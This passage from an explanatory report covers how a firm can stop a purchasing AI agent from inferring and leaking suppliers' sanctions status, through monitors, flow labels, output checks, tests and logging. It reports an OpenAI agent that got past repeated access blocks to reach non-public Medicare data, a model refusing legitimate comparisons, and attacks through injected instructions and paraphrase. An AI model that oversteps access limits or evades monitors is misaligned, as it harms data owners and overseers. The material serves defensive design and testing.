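The firm would pick the wrong bid about a third of the time and still hide little. If the software shifted payment terms by up to ten days, a change from 60 days to prepayment would still be obvious. In the Netflix experiment by Ko and colleagues, GPT-5 still matched most of the records after ratings and dates were altered. Monteiro and colleagues also cite research finding that neither redaction nor differential privacy fully addresses what language models can infer.

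Denying the agent web search removes most of the outside evidence that raised the probability from 56 to 86 per cent in the previous section. This hardly limits the agent's work on a valve tender, since another program can supply exchange rates and technical standards.

### Telling the agent not to draw the inference

The easiest measure is an instruction such as "do not speculate about why orders stopped". Ko and colleagues tested a similar privacy instruction on INFERLINK, the benchmark in which one person appears in both a named and an anonymous table. When the user asked an ordinary business question, Claude 4.5 identified that person in 77 per cent of cases without the instruction and 7 per cent with it. The share of tasks it completed fell only from 97 to 92 per cent.

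How much the same instruction reduced task completion depended on the model and the request. Claude's drop was much larger when the user named a person to find. Its identifications fell from 98 to 3 per cent, but its completed tasks fell from 99 to 45 per cent because it also refused legitimate comparisons. GPT-5's task completion fell only five points in that setting, from 87 to 82 per cent, but ten points on ordinary business questions.

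The researchers counted an identification when the agent stated it in the conversation. The instruction may have stopped Claude from naming people it had already recognised, so the result is better evidence that an instruction keeps an agent from sharing an inference than that it keeps the agent from making one. An injected instruction could also override the original. The manufacturer should include the instruction because it takes little effort to add, but shouldn't rely on it.

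### Following information to its destination

Information-flow control labels data by sensitivity and tracks the labels through each step, so that rules can limit where the results go. It goes back to a military model that Bell and LaPadula published in 1973, which bars a program that can read secret files from writing to less secret ones.

Suppose suppliers 407 and 212 both bid in tender 118.

1. The firm labels each quote with the people who may receive it. The quote from 407 may go to buyers and to 407, and the quote from 212 may go to buyers and to 212.
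2. The agent reads both quotes. Software outside the model adds both labels to the session.
3. The agent drafts an email to 212: "Another bidder's terms worry us. Can you deliver by Friday?"
4. The software gives the draft the combined label. It may go only to people who may receive both quotes, which means the buyers.
5. Supplier 212 isn't one of them, so the software blocks the email.

The rule blocks the email whatever its wording, so the software doesn't have to detect whether the agent has inferred that 407 is in trouble. But it would also block an email containing only "thank you for your quote", since the software can't determine which of the two quotes the agent used. To send such messages, the firm needs a separate session for each supplier, or a fixed template that the agent can't alter.

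The labels are less useful inside the firm. An inference takes on the labels of the data it is based on, and buyers may read all of those data. The agent can therefore tell a buyer that 407 may be under sanctions, even though the buyer has no access to the sanctions record. The firm could add a rule that anything based on both payment terms and order history may go only to compliance. But if the agent has used both to prepare its recommendation, the rule would also block the buyer from receiving the recommendation.

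In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that can enforce rules of this kind. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph and links each one to the earlier ones it may depend on. Before the agent acts, the monitor follows the links back and checks what it finds against written rules. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if it depends on both an untrusted document and sensitive data. A language model can translate such rules from English into the monitor's logic language, but somebody has to check the translation.

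The monitor was called PCAS in the first version, from February 2026. Tallam reports that it raised policy compliance from 48 to 93 per cent across several leading models. The tasks came from customer service, where a typical rule specifies which bookings a customer may cancel, so the figure doesn't measure how well the monitor prevents inference.

A revised version from October, which calls the monitor FORGE, reports more fully on how it affects performance. In simulated airline support, agents completed 81.5 per cent of tasks with the monitor and 74.7 per cent without it. The gain came mostly from tasks in which the monitor had blocked something, apparently because the agent received an explanation and could try again. The median check took less than a thousandth of a second.

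Broad rules reduced task completion much more than narrow ones. On AgentDojo, the test with injected instructions, an agent protected only by a repeated reminder of the user's request completed 83.7 per cent of tasks when nobody attacked it. Palumbo and colleagues then added a label-based policy that blocked important actions once the agent had read untrusted content, and completion fell to 33.2 per cent. Narrower rules, which checked whether the user had asked for a particular action and recipient, raised it to 62.5 per cent. Both policies cut the success rate of attacks from 14.1 per cent to below 1 per cent.

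Like the similar rule in SEAgent, a policy this broad would block nearly every purchase. The monitor also didn't check the agent's final answer to the user. Once the researchers discounted the attempts it had blocked, the remaining successful attacks came through that answer. A suspicion about 407 would reach the buyer in the same way.

### Checking what the agent writes

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, combine label tracking with a check on the text itself. Their system, FlowSeal, protects the private data that a personal assistant can read:

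1. Each protected record has an owner and a list of people who may receive it.
2. When the agent reads a record, software notes that the session has seen it.
3. When the agent tries to send or share something, the software intercepts the call. It lets messages to approved recipients through and blocks messages to banned ones.
4. For anyone else, a separate model receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and answers "safe" or "blocked".

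The separate model isn't given the conversation, so an outsider who has misled the agent can't easily mislead that model too. In one test, outsiders disguised a request for private information as ordinary shared work. They obtained 52.2 per cent of the sensitive items from an agent with a detailed privacy prompt, but only 0.5 per cent when FlowSeal protected it.

Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best of the five other defences that Shim and colleagues tested. Each run cost 1.7 US cents more and took 37 per cent longer than with no defence. The larger drawback was that only 32.7 per cent of the disclosures that the data's owner was willing to allow went through, compared with 61 to 87 per cent under four of the other defences, because the agent asked for consent less often.

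Neither part of the design works well alone. With a filter from earlier research, which checked outgoing messages but did not trace their sources, the agent completed only 25.1 per cent of harmless tasks. When the researchers turned off FlowSeal's text check and blocked every message to an unapproved recipient, the agent completed none.

FlowSeal's check compares a message only with protected records that the agent has read, so it would miss a fact the agent had inferred. The manufacturer could give the checking model the list of holds. But if the software then blocked a remark about regulatory difficulties at supplier 407 and allowed the same remark about supplier 212, the agent could learn which suppliers were on hold by proposing the remark about each one.

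The check therefore has to treat all suppliers alike. It can block any remark about a supplier's legal or financial standing, true or false. This will stop some useful messages, such as a reminder that an insurance certificate is about to expire, and the agent may still find a wording that the checking model misses. Shim and colleagues report that sensitive facts got past their own check mainly through paraphrase. For routine messages, a form with fields for the price, delivery date and specification, and no free text, is safer.

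### Contract terms for inferences

Many firms rent their agents from an outside provider, so what an agent infers about a supplier may end up in that provider's logs. Mayer Brown's *Managing Data Governance Risks Of Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's client update, notes that companies tend to focus on protecting existing confidential information, but an agent can create more. Past prices, purchasing records and internal emails may each reveal little, but an agent that reads all of them may infer how the firm negotiates.

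The update recommends a "derivatives" clause, which extends confidentiality to any inference, correlation or conclusion the agent produces. The contract should also specify who owns these results. If they may be trade secrets, the provider should protect them as it protects the original data, and return or destroy them when the contract ends. If the agent works with data at several levels of confidentiality, the contract can specify how the system will prevent the agent from inferring facts at one level from data at another. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds periodic audits and terms on who is liable for the agent's actions.

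The firm also has to check its existing contracts. A supplier that lets the manufacturer's employees read its technical documents hasn't necessarily agreed to let an agent index them or keep them in memory.

A contract can discourage a provider from reusing or selling an inference, but it doesn't stop the agent from forming one or telling a buyer. The firm can claim damages only if it can prove what happened, which is hard when the evidence is a sentence in somebody else's log. A confidentiality clause also doesn't correct a false inference. If the agent wrongly concludes that 407 is under sanctions, the provider may keep that conclusion secret while the agent continues to rely on it.

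### Keeping a suspicion out of the ranking

The manufacturer can limit what the agent does with a suspicion by having ordinary code rank the bids. The agent extracts the price, payment terms and delivery date, and judges whether the quote meets the specification. The code then calculates comparable prices and sorts the qualifying bids, so Supplier 407's rank is based on its figures. A buyer who wants to choose another bid has to pick a reason from a list that doesn't include "general concerns".

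The agent can still influence the result through the figures it supplies. It might read an ambiguous specification strictly for 407 and generously for 212, or ask only 212 for a better price. To reduce this, the firm can remove suppliers' names before the agent judges the specifications, and send every bidder the same questions. Even without names, the agent may recognise a supplier from its products or writing style.

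A fixed formula also doesn't count advantages that nobody thought to include. If 212 offers to keep spare valves in stock near the plant, the formula ignores this, and the buyer has to read the quotes herself to notice it.

### Whether the agent should report a suspicion

These measures could also make the agent miss warning signs. Suppose a quote is well below the market rate and gives one loading port in the delivery terms but another on the packing list. An agent that follows its instructions would compare the price and ignore the ports.

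Staying silent could harm the firm, which is liable even if nobody there knew the supplier was under sanctions. The warning signs in the Adani case were similar, and an agent that reads every quote in full might be the first to notice such signs. If it noted a suspicion in its log and nobody followed it up, investigators could later ask why.

But an agent that reports freely spreads suspicions that nobody has checked. A buyer who reads that 407 "may be under sanctions" cannot verify it, and she may avoid the company for years or repeat the remark to a colleague. Another agent may later read the suspicion as fact. If it is correct, the buyer has learned what compliance decided to withhold from her.

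Withholding data from the agent makes its reports less useful. Of the 16 suppliers that want prepayment and whose orders have stopped, nine are already on a sanctions hold, so reporting them adds nothing to what compliance knows. Suppose one of the other seven is an undiscovered case, and each takes two hours to check. Compliance would find it within 14 hours. If the agent couldn't see payment terms and reported every supplier whose orders had stopped, compliance would have 140 suppliers to check, which would take up to 280 hours.

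This is a weak reason to give the agent the payment terms, because compliance can search for the same pattern itself. Compliance knows which suppliers are on a sanctions hold and can get the other records. The agent is most useful for spotting details, such as the two ports, in documents that compliance doesn't normally read.

A one-way report to compliance answers much of both objections. The agent fills in a form with the supplier's number, the document and what it noticed, for example "the loading port on page 1 differs from the one on page 3". The form has no field for conclusions, so the agent doesn't write that the supplier may be under sanctions. Only compliance can read the form, and the host deletes it from the session. The agent receives the same acknowledgement every time and never learns the outcome.

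The agent should then carry on with the tender. Tallam instead describes a system that halts and alerts a person when it is unsure of its authority. Under one protocol that Tallam cites, 79.5 per cent of actions went ahead automatically, 6.1 per cent went to a person and 14.4 per cent were blocked. Halting makes sense when it is unclear whether the agent has permission, but a sudden halt over a suspicion about a supplier would show the buyer that something was wrong with one of the bids.

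If the agent carries on after reporting a supplier, the order may go out before compliance has read the report. An automatic hold on every reported supplier would prevent this, but a company could then block a rival by planting a false claim about that rival in its own quote. The manufacturer could instead release all orders once a day, after compliance has read the new reports. Every order then waits for the same review, so the wait doesn't reveal which supplier the agent reported. For urgent orders, a compliance officer would have to read any reports immediately.

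Compliance also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If supplier 407 bids in 12 tenders with the same shipping papers, the agent may file 12 reports, all based on one observation. An officer who finds an innocent explanation should record it in the supplier's file and close the other reports, or 407 will come under suspicion again at the next tender.

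## Testing the limit and watching it in use

Before the purchasing agent handles real tenders, a reviewer should confirm that it can't reach restricted data and can still compare bids, and check how much it can infer about suppliers from the data it may read. The firm needs all three results, because a limit that blocked every call would keep the data safe but make the agent useless. The reviewer shouldn't be one of the engineers who built the controls, since they would probably test only the cases they had already thought of.

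### Access tests

The reviewer lists every kind of restricted data and every tool the agent has, then tries to read each kind through each tool. The manufacturer restricts four kinds of data, which are bank details, screening results, risk scores and investigation notes. If the agent has six tools, such as a database query, a document search and an email reader, there are 24 combinations. The reviewer tries each one for a junior buyer, the head of purchasing and the nightly job with no user, making 72 attempts. The reviewer should also try to read quotes from other tenders, filter a query by a restricted column, reuse an expired token, and use a grant for supplier 407 to read about supplier 212.

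The reviewer should send these calls directly to the enforcement point with the agent's token, bypassing the model. Otherwise, the model may not request risk scores, and the reviewer won't learn that the database would have returned them. Before each call, the reviewer should read a permitted record through the same tool, because a broken connection also returns nothing, which the reviewer could mistake for a working limit.

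One attempt per case is usually enough when fixed rules make the decision. Tests that go through the model need many runs, because the same request can lead to different actions. In these tests, the reviewer hides instructions in quotes and emails and lets the agent work through the tender. If 300 such runs produce no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, using the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of clean runs. This estimate applies only to the attacks the reviewer tried.

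The reviewer can also plant marked false records in the restricted data. For example, the investigation notes could describe an invented company, Halvik Flow Controls, and an inquiry with the made-up name "Copper Lantern". Nobody could guess that name, so if it appears in a draft email, the notes have leaked. Each restricted store needs its own marker so that the reviewer can tell which store leaked. The reviewer should search for the markers in the agent's answers, messages, saved memories and cached results.

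Compliance has to know which records are false, or an officer may spend a day investigating Halvik. A search that finds no markers doesn't rule out every leak. The agent may paraphrase a note and leave out the marker, and it can infer a supplier's status without reading any planted record.

### Usefulness tests

To find out how much the limit hinders the agent's work, the firm can rerun 100 past tenders on a copy of its systems, once with the limit and once with broad access. The copy should contain invented data in place of the restricted records. The reviewer then compares the two runs on completed tasks, wrongful refusals and delay.

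Suppose the agent completes 94 tenders with broad access and 90 with the limit. A completed tender can still have a poor result. For example, an agent that can't see payment terms may pick a prepaid bid that is more expensive. The reviewer should also compare each recommended bid with the best bid by the finance department's figures.

Suppose also that the agent makes 4,000 tool calls and the enforcement point refuses 60. The reviewer finds that 45 of those asked for data the tender didn't need, so the other 15 were wrongly refused. That is fewer than one in 250 legitimate calls, but if the 15 refusals fall in 12 different tenders, the limit disrupted 12 per cent of the tenders. Who can correct a wrongful refusal depends on its cause. An engineer can fix a rule that doesn't match the table of permitted data, but if the table leaves out a necessary field, the data owner has to decide whether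 to add it.

An order that stops because the supplier is on hold doesn't count as a wrongful refusal, since the firm couldn't have bought from that supplier anyway.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for people. If 95 tenders take ten minutes each and five wait six hours for compliance, the median is still ten minutes, so the reviewer should report the longest waits as well as the median.

### The inference test

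For this test, compliance creates 200 synthetic suppliers, 100 of them on a sanctions hold. Each has a code number and ordinary purchasing records. The agent guesses each supplier's status in a new session so that it can't learn from the other suppliers. The reviewer tells the agent that half are on hold. Otherwise it might assume that holds are rare, answer "no" every time, and score 50 per cent however much the records reveal.

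The agent takes the test three times, with different data. These results are invented:

| What the agent receives | Correct guesses out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A code number only | 103 | 51.5% |
| All permitted data | 132 | 66% |
| Permitted data without payment terms | 116 | 58% |

An agent that knew nothing would be right about half the time. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the result, is

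√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The 66 per cent score is 16 points above chance, or about four and a half standard errors. Chance would produce a score that high less than once in 100,000 tests, so the permitted data contain some information about a supplier's status. The score with only a code number is well within the range expected from chance. If it had been much higher, the reviewer would suspect a mistake in the test, such as giving the first 100 code numbers to the suppliers on hold.

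Without payment terms, the agent gets 16 fewer suppliers right. To judge whether that drop is luck, the reviewer counts the guesses that changed in each direction. Suppose 28 went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. If payment terms made no difference, the 40 changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. Payment terms therefore probably help the agent guess. Its accuracy without them, 58 per cent, is still more than two standard errors above chance, so other fields probably help it too.

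The agent may also be missing much of what it could infer from the data. In the earlier example, 18 of the 20 suppliers on a sanctions hold had moved to prepayment, stopped getting orders despite quoting the lowest price, or both. Only 102 of the other 980 had. A simple rule that guessed "on hold" for any supplier with either clue would classify about 180 of the 200 synthetic suppliers correctly (90 per cent). Compliance should run a rule like this alongside the agent, because a newer model might find the pattern that this one missed.

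#### Copying the real correlations

The synthetic records have to contain the same clues as the real ones. If compliance assigned payment terms and order histories at random, agents could infer nothing from them. Every agent would score about 50 per cent, and the firm would wrongly conclude that its data were safe.

In synthetic data, the clues also have to occur together as often as they do in reality. Among the 980 suppliers that are not on a sanctions hold, 5 per cent want prepayment and about 6 per cent have lost orders despite the lowest quote. If these clues were unrelated, about three of the 980 would have both, but in the example seven do. Synthetic data that treated the clues as unrelated would put the probability that a supplier with both is on hold at 75 per cent (9/12) instead of 56 per cent.

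Twenty real cases are a small sample on which to model test cases. If 12 of the 20 include a request for prepayment, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. Compliance can therefore run the test with weaker and stronger correlations to see how much the score depends on them.

Testing on the real suppliers would avoid this copying, but a balanced test would have only 40 suppliers and a standard error of about 8 points. Using real suppliers could also send the firm's suspicions to an outside model provider. But a test on invented suppliers can't show what the model already knows about real companies.

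#### From the test score to a real supplier

The 66 per cent is not the probability that a real supplier is on hold when the agent guesses that it is. Suppose the agent was right about 64 of the 100 suppliers on hold and 68 of the 100 others. It then guessed "on hold" 96 times and was right 64 times, or 67 per cent. But only 20 of the firm's 1,000 real suppliers are on a sanctions hold. At the same accuracy, the agent would flag about 13 of those 20 and 314 of the other 980, so the probability that a flagged supplier is on a sanctions hold would be

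13/327 ≈ 4 per cent.

That is only twice the 2 per cent for an average supplier. But the average can hide a few suppliers whose records make them easy to guess. Asking the agent how confident it is in each guess would help find them.

Compliance uses a balanced sample because a random sample of 200 suppliers would contain only about four on a sanctions hold. An agent that answered "not on hold" for every supplier would then be right about 98 per cent of the time.

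#### What a pass covers

The firm should choose the pass mark before the test. If it treats 114 or more correct guesses as evidence of a leak, luck alone will cause a false alarm in about one test in 30. But if the agent's true accuracy is 55 per cent, the test will miss the leak about two times in three. A larger sample would catch weak leaks more reliably.

A pass also applies only to the model and wording the reviewer used. In the INFERLINK experiment by Ko and colleagues, for instance, GPT-5 identified far more people when asked to. The reviewer should therefore ask directly for a supplier's status, and also ask ordinary questions such as "Which of these bidders would you avoid, and why?"

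The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of security tests on agents, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. They suggest sampling several answers to the same prompt and giving the agent more time to reason. In the inference test, this would better show how much the agent could work out if a buyer pressed it.

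### What the log has to contain

Once the agent is in use, a reviewer has to be able to reconstruct who authorised each call. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by seven elements, which can serve as log fields. For the agent's request to read why supplier 407 is on hold, they might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of authority | Buyer on tender 118, then the purchasing agent | Whose request it was, and who passed it on |
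| Operation | Read | Whether the call could change anything |
| Target | Reason for hold | Which data the agent wanted |
| Arguments | Supplier 407 | Which record |
| Scope | Grant 2031, approved by a named compliance officer | Which decision allowed the call |
| Time and session | 10:21, session 6 | Whether the grant was still valid |
| Provenance | An email from 407, read at 10:19 | What text may have prompted the call |

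The manufacturer should also record the outcome, the policy version and the model version. Without the policy version, a reviewer might judge a call from March by rules the manufacturer wrote in June.

Surapani and colleagues want a person to be able to trace what an agent did with their authority, and to contest it. The firm can test this by picking 20 logged calls at random and asking someone from another department to name who authorised each one, using only the log. If any answer is "a shared account", the log needs fixing.

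The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that logs of agents' work are often long and repetitive. At 200,000 calls a year, nobody at the manufacturer could read them all. The agencies recommend prioritizing cases where a control stopped something or a person refused an action, and regularly auditing changes to agents' identities and privileges.

### Signs that access is widening

Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, uses the term "authority drift" for access that grows beyond what somebody approved. An agent may take on the rights of a system it connects to, or a developer may add a tool to solve an immediate problem, and nobody assesses the agent's total access. In a Netskope-sponsored survey of 275 US federal IT and security leaders, 24 per cent reported high or complete visibility into how AI systems use software interfaces. Netskope sells products for monitoring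 such traffic, so it benefits from a low figure.

The manufacturer can measure drift with a weekly software check that lists every field the agent can read and compares the list with the approved table. This catches access the agent has gained but not yet used, which wouldn't appear in a log of its calls. Other warning signs are a grant that someone keeps renewing, a rise in the number of records read per tender, and a new tool added without approval.

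Unused permissions are another sign that the scope is too wide, but the firm has to wait long enough before removing them. Suppose one order in 300 needs a certain field. In a week with 100 orders, there is about a 72 per cent chance that none of them needs it, so a firm that reviewed usage weekly would often conclude that the field was useless. Over a quarter with 1,250 orders, that chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. Frequent use doesn't prove that the agent needs a field, because agents often read more than the task requires.

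### When to test again

When the firm switches to a new model, it should rerun all the tests that involve the model, because the new one may infer more, follow different injected instructions or refuse different requests. A new model alone doesn't affect the calls that the reviewer sent directly to the enforcement point, because they test the firm's own software. If an outside provider can update a model without changing its name, the firm should also run a short, fixed set of tests every week.

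A new tool adds another route to the data, so the reviewer has to test whether the agent can use it to reach each kind of restricted data. The reviewer should also check what the agent can learn by combining the tool with data it already has. For example, an agent with web search could look up the names that appear in price quotes.

When a new data set is added, the inference test matters most. The reviewer runs it with and without the new fields and compares the scores, as with payment terms. If warehouse staff start recording which bank each supplier uses, the agent's score might rise from 66 to 75 per cent even though nobody has changed its access to sanctions data.

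The firm can also give the agent little access at first and widen it after good results, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise. They want organisations to be ready to reduce that access if the agent fails.

### The Drift token theft

In August 2025, attackers took data from hundreds of companies using the credentials of one AI agent, Drift, a sales chatbot that companies put on their websites. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected it to the accounts of Salesloft's customers at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. In Google's report on the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

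Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen as saying that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Not all of them necessarily lost data.

*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, reports that Salesloft confirmed the attackers had accessed its development platform between March and June and stolen the tokens. Kovalsky's account differs in saying that nobody had to breach Drift itself. Salesforce received valid tokens and returned the data they allowed. The attack didn't depend on a flaw in Salesforce or on Drift behaving strangely.

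If the attackers took the tokens by June, they still had access in August. A token that expired after 15 minutes would have been useless by then, unless the attackers had also stolen the means to renew it. Kovalsky argues that Drift's access was broader than any single task required. Narrower access would have limited what the attackers could steal from each customer.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, two days after the last theft Google had dated. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft alerted customers that day to reconnect the two systems, without indicating that tokens had been stolen. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also accessed a very small number of email accounts through Drift, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Customers could still investigate because the logs survived.

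To prepare for a similar theft, the manufacturer can simulate a stolen token in its access tests. The reviewer copies the agent's token to another computer, checks what it can read from there, and times how long the firm takes to cancel it. If an outside provider runs the agent, the test should cover the provider's tokens too. The firm should also search permitted emails and comments for passwords, because the table of permitted data won't list them. A sudden rise in the number of records read should trigger an alert even if the policy allows every read.

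### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. While researching medical spending, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and early on 19 June it gained access to both public and non-public data. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks.

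The data appear to have been statistics rather than patient files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that they were aggregated and contained no personal information. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the incident doesn't indicate how often a commercial purchasing agent would do the same. But like other agents described earlier, it looked for another way in after a refusal, and a test that stops at the refusal would miss this. The manufacturer's reviewer should refuse the agent a field it needs, let it continue, and examine what it tries next. The network check that limits the agent to approved destinations is also important,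 because the firm can't rely on other organisations' websites to keep the agent out.

Neither organisation noticed the access when it happened. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it occurred, following a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, and staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

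OpenAI has since told an Australian parliamentary committee that it monitors its models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in unexpected ways. Infobae reports that the company said this monitoring let it notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. In November, the Australian government said it would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately.

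The manufacturer can test its response by having the agent try to read forbidden data on a Friday evening, without warning the staff on call. The reviewer then records how long it takes someone to see the alert, stop the agent and tell the data owner.
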